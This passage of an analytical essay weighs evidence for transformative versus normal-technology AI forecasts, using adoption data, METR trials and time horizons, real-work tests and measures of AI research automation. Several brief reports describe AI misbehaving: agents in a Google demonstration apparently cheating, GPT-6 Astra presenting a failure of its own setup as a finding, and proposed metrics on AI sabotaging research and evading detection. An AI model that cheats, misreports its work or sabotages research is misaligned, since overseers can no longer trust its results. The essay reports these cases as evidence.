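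Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with PCs because a PC was expensive, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. A comparison with the internet would have the same problem, since early internet users had to buy a computer and a connection, whereas AI users already had both. Counting users also ignores how much people used each technology.

Electricity is a closer comparison for intensity of use. The economic historian Paul David calculated in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 17 years after the first central power station opened in New York. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Generative AI assisted 6.3% of working hours three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. By these figures, AI use has grown several times faster, although the motors drove the machines on their own, while AI only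 helped with the work done in those hours.

Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies depends as much on the starting date as on the measure. In the historical cases that Goldman Sachs's economists studied, about half of businesses were using the technology 20 years after the breakthrough. If the Census rate keeps rising at its current pace, half of US businesses will use AI by late 2029. That is seven years after ChatGPT but 17 years after the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition with neural networks. The earlier date is defensible because the Census question covers all kinds of machine learning, and measured from that date, AI is only slightly ahead of the earlier technologies.

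### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has delegated prescribing to AI in stages, through two pilots. The first let one company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The second began in October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. That AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

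A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check only a weekly sample. Full delegation, meaning that nobody checks the work case by case, therefore begins after 500 patients.

That is quick compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor describe for hospital software, but the stakes are also low. If none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but if regulators tolerate only one serious error in 10,000 prescriptions of a medicine, they would need about 30,000 patients without one.

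The arithmetic gives some support to the idea of a safety-related speed limit, since nobody can collect those cases in advance. But a popular service could treat 30,000 patients within months, so the delay for common medicines could be short. It would be much longer for rare conditions and for drugs whose harms take years to appear. The most useful evidence will be whether Utah extends new prescriptions from skin creams to drugs with serious side effects, and how many other states follow.

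### Levels of delegation that would favour either forecast by 2030

The projections below extend recent growth. For hours, they assume that use keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

| Measure | Latest reading | End of 2030 on current trend | Reading that would separate the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | 24.6% | About 60% | None |
| Working hours with AI assistance | 6.3% | About 20% | Above 50% would mildly favour the transformative-AI forecast |
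| Work delegated to AI | No regular figure; fewer than 2% of firms had replaced more than a few tasks | Unknown | A tenth of all paid work, including high-stakes work, would strongly favour the transformative-AI forecast |

A tenth of paid work means tasks that took up 10% of working hours in 2025 and that AI now does with at most occasional checks. High-stakes work might include prescribing most common drugs, approving loans or changing the software that runs a power grid. If, for illustration, the chance of delegation reaching this level by the end of 2030 is 40% under the transformative-AI forecast and 2% under the normal-technology forecast, the likelihood ratio is 20. A reader who began at even odds would give the transformative-AI forecast a probability of about 95%. If delegation stays below that level, the ratio is about 0.61 and the probability falls to 38%.

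Much lower levels of delegation would be more telling if AI had become far more capable in the meantime. If AI in 2030 performed better than doctors and accountants in fair trials, yet people still checked nearly all of its work, that would count strongly against the AI Futures Project's claim that capable AI removes the barriers to its own use. If AI still made frequent mistakes, the same level of delegation would show only that people were being sensible.

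To measure how much work firms delegate to AI, the Census Bureau would have to ask them how much work AI completes without a person reviewing each case, and how long the reviews take. An employee who approves 200 AI decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each, and a survey that counts those decisions as checked will greatly understate delegation.

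## Experiments and trials on real work

Surveys measure how often people use AI, but people can use a tool for hours without getting more done. Both camps expect a gap between test scores and finished work, though *AI 2027* predicts a smaller one than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Since 2025, researchers have measured this gap by giving AI, or people using AI, work that somebody needed done.

### Randomised trials of programmers

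In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had worked on the large open-source projects in the trial for an average of five years. They listed 246 fixes and improvements that their projects needed anyway, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

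The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

Random assignment makes METR's trial good evidence of cause and effect for those programmers and those tools. The slowdown is a poor guide to AI's effect on programmers today, because the models were far weaker than current ones and the programmers knew their own code unusually well. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is still relevant, because most survey figures for time saved, including the 2.2% of US working hours in the previous section, rest on people's own estimates.

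METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero effect. Mogensen and Stockton note in *Beyond benchmarks* that the newer results point in the opposite direction from those of the first trial, but that problems with the newer trial's method limit confidence in them.

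The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but saves no time on the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds three of those four, the measured saving is only 7%. Timing the work had also become harder, because a programmer could leave several AI agents running and do something else.

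So the follow-up probably understates the benefit, but nobody can tell by how much. The refusals suggest that programmers value AI highly, but they do not establish that it saves time, since the programmers in the first trial valued it too. AI companies could avoid the problem in the internal experiments that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has asked for. If they assigned whole teams at random and measured everything each team produced, nobody could withhold a task.

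### How METR measures a time horizon

Trials of this kind measure people working with AI. METR's time horizons measure what AI can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

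*probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than a person would take.

The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years, and later models improved faster. METR soon needed longer tasks, so *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Within months, these tasks were also too short for the best models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence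 interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable.

In November METR published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In January Cotra had put the median forecast for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too low. The 27-hour result is close to the January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

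At that pace, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the assumptions behind longer timelines will need revising if AI can complete multiweek software projects autonomously. On the current trend, the horizon would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027.

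Two statistical checks suggest that the time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

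Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to discount some of the growth in time horizons before 2025, but not the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

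### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few employers would accept work that was right only half the time. The table shows how quickly the feasible task length shrinks as the required reliability rises. It uses a horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, sets *k* at 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
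|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. If so, requiring higher reliability delays when AI can do a given job but does not change the trend.

It also matters whether an agent's failures are predictable. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can learn to avoid tasks on which an agent always fails, but if failures are random, they have to check everything, which may take longer than doing the work.

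METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions and a clear test of success. Neither the people nor the agents have background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI repairs open-source software. Maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

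Kinniment and colleagues therefore added work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best when a computer can check them. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so their judgement lags but is still getting better.

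Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A few more years of doubling at this rate would support the project's view that capability can rise quickly. If the doubling stopped in 2027, the project's forecast would lose one of its main pieces of evidence. Continued doubling would weaken the normal-technology forecast less, because that forecast predicts slow effects whether or not the doubling continues.

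### Real assignments from employers and clients

A more direct approach is to give AI a job that someone has already paid a person to do. In October 2025, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In nearly half of the failures the work was below a professional standard, and in more than a third it was incomplete or the files were unusable. Those agents are more than a year old, so the 2.5% is a baseline for later models but doesn't show what AI can do now.

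Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of these tasks, and AI failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) repeated the exercise in October with more tasks, each with a list of requirements based on what Epoch expects of employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

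GPT-6 Astra made a typical error of judgement in a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone with research experience would probably have suspected the set-up first.

Suppose a task has ten requirements and AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It would score 65% on average but meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If automation requires meeting all ten, AI can score 65% and still automate almost none of the work.

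| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Most of the gain in finished work comes after the average score is already high. This helps explain why economic effects have lagged behind test scores, and means the lag could end quickly. Epoch has already dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

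*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard for employees. The normal-technology camp would expect record test scores alongside no fully automated tasks, though one month is too short to show a trend. Epoch is also a small research organisation whose staff write the requirements and judge the work. Its tests assess one workplace carefully but provide little evidence about nursing or sales.

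The choice of tasks affects any result of this kind. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to tests that select fields by their share of the economy. They chose 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and AI research. Such a test suits the transformative-AI forecast, in which a few fields drive the rest. The broad selection that Kan and colleagues reject would be more useful for predicting economy-wide productivity in 2030.

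### An operating system and two rewritten programs

Some projects are too long and expensive to repeat, so researchers can only watch an agent attempt one and describe what happens. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues call these open-world evaluations. They think researchers can learn things from these evaluations that they can't learn from benchmarks, if they agree on rules for running and reporting them.

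A Google demonstration in May 2026 illustrates the case for rules on how such experiments are run and reported. Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Kapoor and Narayanan's group points out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google did not define what counted as human help or report how many earlier attempts there had been. In one earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat, and the team then changed the set-up and started again. Simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples, yet Google reported no check for copied code and did not release the code, the prompt or the logs.

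If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its developer tries ten times, the chance of at least one success to announce is 65%. A single success therefore shows that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The group still give Google credit for publishing the cost, and accept the growing evidence that agents can make progress on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

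Engineers' accounts of two large rewrites add to that evidence. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the rewrite in 11 days. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

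These projects went into real products, which makes them stronger evidence than a demonstration. Developers also delegated a lot of the work to AI. To read all of Bun's old code in 11 eight-hour days, an engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute, so automatic tests must have done most of the checking. But a rewrite suits AI unusually well, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Neither account has a comparison group, and companies rarely publish blog posts about failed rewrites. Both companies also have an interest in the result, since Bun belongs to Anthropic and GitHub sells Copilot.

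GitHub's estimate implies that the work took between a seventh and a third of the usual time. The gain to the economy may be smaller than this speedup suggests, because GitHub might never have attempted the rewrite if it would have occupied a team for a year. In that case, AI added a useful improvement but didn't save anyone a year of work.

### Personal agents

Everyday errands are short, but people expect them to go right nearly every time. Both camps allow that AI may still be unreliable at them at the end of 2029, but products that attempt them went on sale in 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through a user's accounts, became available to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's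 rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

These numbers measure adoption, so they don't show whether the agents are reliable. A test of computer use gives a rough idea. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where AI operates ordinary software through the screen, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A 27% failure rate would be too high for a travel agent, though booking a flight is probably easier than many of the test's tasks.

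The launches therefore do not show that Narayanan's condition about a personal assistant has been met. A fair trial would give an agent several hundred ordinary errands and count serious mistakes, such as booking a ticket to the wrong city. If the agent made no serious mistakes in 300 errands, the rule of three used above for prescriptions would put its rate of serious mistakes below 1%.

Narayanan thinks agents become reliable only through use, so what a good result means would depend on when it came. Muse and Dots are now getting plenty of use. If they improve slowly over three years as their developers fix the problems users complain about, that would support his view.

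### Whether real work is catching up

The direction of the gap between tests and work is more informative than its size. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs on their own staff's tasks. At 80% reliability, Naam's time horizon from test scores is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam concludes that the best-known forecasts are badly misleading.

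The comparison has weaknesses. Naam estimates the test horizons from a general capability index because METR has not measured all the models. Naam also discusses the objection that some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would make its measured horizon very short.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be only 18 months behind the tests. If the gap stayed that size, the transformative-AI forecast would come true that much later than the tests suggest. The normal-technology forecast depends on the gap widening. Naam reports that it is widening, since OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But that is four months of data from one company, and staff may hand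 over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

The next two years should settle much of this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon on this work at roughly three hours. By November 2028, it will be about 300 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, but 12 hours if it doubles once a year. Measurement errors like today's could not obscure a difference that large.

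Suppose the chance that AI agents finish half of all month-long research tasks by the end of 2028 is 50% under the transformative-AI forecast and 5% under the normal-technology forecast. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise a reader's probability for the transformative-AI forecast from 50% to about 91%. Failure would lower it from 50% to about 34%. The result would count only if companies sampled the tasks from all their researchers' work before anyone decided which ones to give to AI.

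## How much of AI companies' own research AI does

If the transformative-AI forecast is right, AI companies' own research should speed up well before national statistics change. Most published figures describe how much of that research AI does. The speed of the whole research programme is better evidence but harder to measure.

### Share of the work and speed of the programme

Suppose a team improves its models through a series of experiments that take 20 days each. Each one runs on the company's chips for 18 days, and people spend the other two writing code, studying the results and deciding what to try next. AI then takes over 95% of the people's work and does it almost instantly. Each experiment now takes 18.1 days, so the programme runs only about 10% faster.

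AI might also learn to choose experiments so well that the team needs only half as many. The programme would then run about 2.2 times as fast as at the start, and AI's share of the work might still be 95%.

Lines of code are an especially poor measure of how much of the research AI does. An engineer who writes 100 useful lines a day might continue to do so and also ask AI for 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody needs. AI would then have written 90% of the code without adding anything to the research.

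### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Four concern supervision: whether a company would catch an AI that tried to sabotage its research, how prone its AI systems are to sabotage, how often they have tried it, and how many defects AI's work contains. The table lists the other ten.

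| Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tests | Whether AI could do the work | The tests are tidier than research and mostly cover software |
| Trials of people, AI, and people with AI on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Trials are expensive, and results depend on the people's skill |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast methods improve | It does not show why they improve |
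| Staff estimates of the time AI saves | Which tasks AI speeds up | People judge their own speed badly |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether AI chooses directions | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to directing AI | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Whether a few people with AI can do the work of many | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
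| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it runs AI workers | Companies have to classify each use |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing people | The share also rises when chips get dearer |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | How much the company delegates | AI may rarely use the permission |

Only the computing power needed to reach a fixed score directly measures the speed of progress. Headcount could rise while AI takes over more of the research, because AI makes human researchers more valuable until it can replace them. A company might keep hiring until automation is nearly complete, so job cuts would be a very late warning.

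Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra has proposed measuring the fraction of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is a better statistic than the share of code that AI writes, because if AI writes 90% of the changes but people read every one, the company can merge code no faster than people can read it. Cotra also wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Companies now tend to announce scores when they release a model, so they could have a much stronger one in use internally without anyone outside knowing.

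Chan and colleagues disagree with Cotra about who should see the data. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Cotra doubts that totals would hide much with so few leading companies, and fears that a small agency could not interpret the figures quickly enough. Cotra's case for publishing the metrics seems stronger, at least for figures that reveal no research methods, because nobody yet knows which metrics work best.

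### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for each stage of research, and AI's share is highest in writing code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI generates 50% of new code at Google, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite.

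An automated reviewer at Anthropic reads every proposed code change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. But Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck, so people must still be checking a lot of the code.

AI has improved fastest at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. In one test, Claude must speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

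The evidence on choosing research directions is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, five months earlier, was 51%. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A company can't yet hand over these decisions unless it can tell in advance when the researcher is about to choose badly.

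In another project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

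The report omits several figures that would be most useful for the two forecasts: Cotra's fraction of changes both written and reviewed by AI, the time researchers spend on each kind of work, the growth in Anthropic's computing power, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up the whole research programme. The nearest substitute for the last figure is a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI as without it.

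Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In the METR trial described above, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR (2026) still runs its own surveys because they are cheap and can address questions that trials can't, but it warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. If the bias stays about the same, a rise over time in answers to the same question should be more trustworthy than any single answer.

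### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis published by METR, estimates what eight times as much code means for research. If AI helps only with code, the simplest version is:

*increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code multiplies their output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result is nearly the same if code is a poor substitute for other research work. In that case, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other tasks, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The extra time for other tasks would still multiply their output by about 2.75.

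But new code may be worth less than old code. AI speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, and accounting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Applying a middle value to Anthropic would lower researchers' uplift to about 2.

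Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Anthropic's output per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times within two quarters, though the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

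A researcher who works 2.5 times as fast still has to wait for experiments. This is the most common objection to forecasts of rapid self-improvement. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that takes it into account:

*speed of research = (researchers' uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45*

| Quantity at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Times its level before AI |
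|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 |
| Researcher's output, by Kwa's central estimate | About 2.5 |
| Speed of research with the same computing power | About 1.7 |

By this formula, researchers' uplift would have to reach about 3.5 to double the speed of research, so the need for computing power weakens AI's effect considerably but does not cancel it. Computing power is also growing, by Kwa's estimate threefold a year, and that growth alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. This makes it harder to tell how much of any acceleration comes from AI.

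### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The assessment followed 11 weeks of work at the company, including about 15 staff interviews and access to internal data on models, chips and staffing.

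The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

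The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the trend when the models are combined.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be so, since METR took no payment and had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

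Anthropic's own estimates also rose during 2026. In April the company said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. In its August risk report it said publicly that the gain was "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. For choosing between the two forecasts, a factor of 1.9 is almost as good evidence as 2.1.

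### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an outside check

The public index lets anyone check whether models are improving faster, whatever companies report about their methods. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record about a week later, so the above-trend score is less likely to be due to a quirk of one company's training.

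Fable 5.2's five-point lead over the previous record equals about four months of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year, so this one record is weak evidence of a lasting change. The next year will be more informative. Starting from 174, the best score would reach about 188 in November 2027 at the old rate and about 202 at twice that rate, a gap nearly three times as large as Fable 5.2's lead.

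The public index may also show an acceleration late, because companies use models they have not released. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Including more of them raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

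### Other causes of faster progress

Models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. Suppose that every year a company triples the size of its training runs, and better methods make each unit of computing power four times as effective. Together, these have the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computing power each year. To progress twice as fast, the company needs a 12-fold gain every six months, or 144-fold a year. It could make training runs 36 times as large each year while methods improved as before, or it could keep tripling them while methods improved 48-fold a year. Only the second case would suggest that research itself had sped up.

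Companies have more money for chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. New methods invented by people can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, such as ChatGPT's "thinking" models.

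METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and think that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Their reasons for the 80% figure are redacted, so it deserves less confidence than the estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

Records of training compute alone would not settle the matter, because some methods work better at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A company that suddenly became able to do larger runs would seem to have improved its methods, even if it had invented nothing new.

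To separate the causes, a company could train models with its old and new methods at several sizes, which would show how much of the gain comes from methods. It would also have to report how many chips it used for experiments and how many researchers it employed, since more of either should produce better methods. If methods had improved much faster than the chips and researchers could account for, AI would be the most likely cause. The strongest test would be the trial with randomly assigned teams suggested above, if every team had the same number of chips. Few companies would accept the cost, but even a three-month trial would be informative.

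If AI is the main cause, its uplift to individual researchers must be far more than twofold. In the example above, methods have to improve fourfold about every four months instead of every year, which is 2.8 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a similar speedup of two to three times. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and experiments matter equally, so the uplift has to be the square of the speedup, or between four and nine. The uplift also has to keep growing to maintain the new pace as the easiest discoveries run out, so Cotra estimates that it is about 10 today.

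Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra's figure is similar, but it could easily be half or twice as large under other reasonable assumptions. Kwa's requirement of 3.5 is lower mainly because it is the uplift needed to double the speed of research, while Cotra's is the uplift needed to double the improvement in models. Part of that improvement comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly provide.

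### How the AI Futures Project's estimates changed

The AI Futures Project has revised its estimates of uplift and how it makes them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, later data had raised this to about 75%.

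The project's forecasting model at first used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable AI would have to be before a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project was never sure which time horizon would be long enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a new preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, based on how much AI speeds up engineers, or "uplift". They subtract 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. For example, if uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, the remainder would have doubled from 0.5 to 1. At that rate, uplift would reach 3 after another six months and 5 six months after that.

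When the uplift is small, small errors in staff estimates of it can change the forecast a lot. If the true starting value in the example were 1.25, the remainder would have doubled twice in six months, and the forecast growth would be much faster.

In November, after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times its old pace and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The update puts this AI-caused acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

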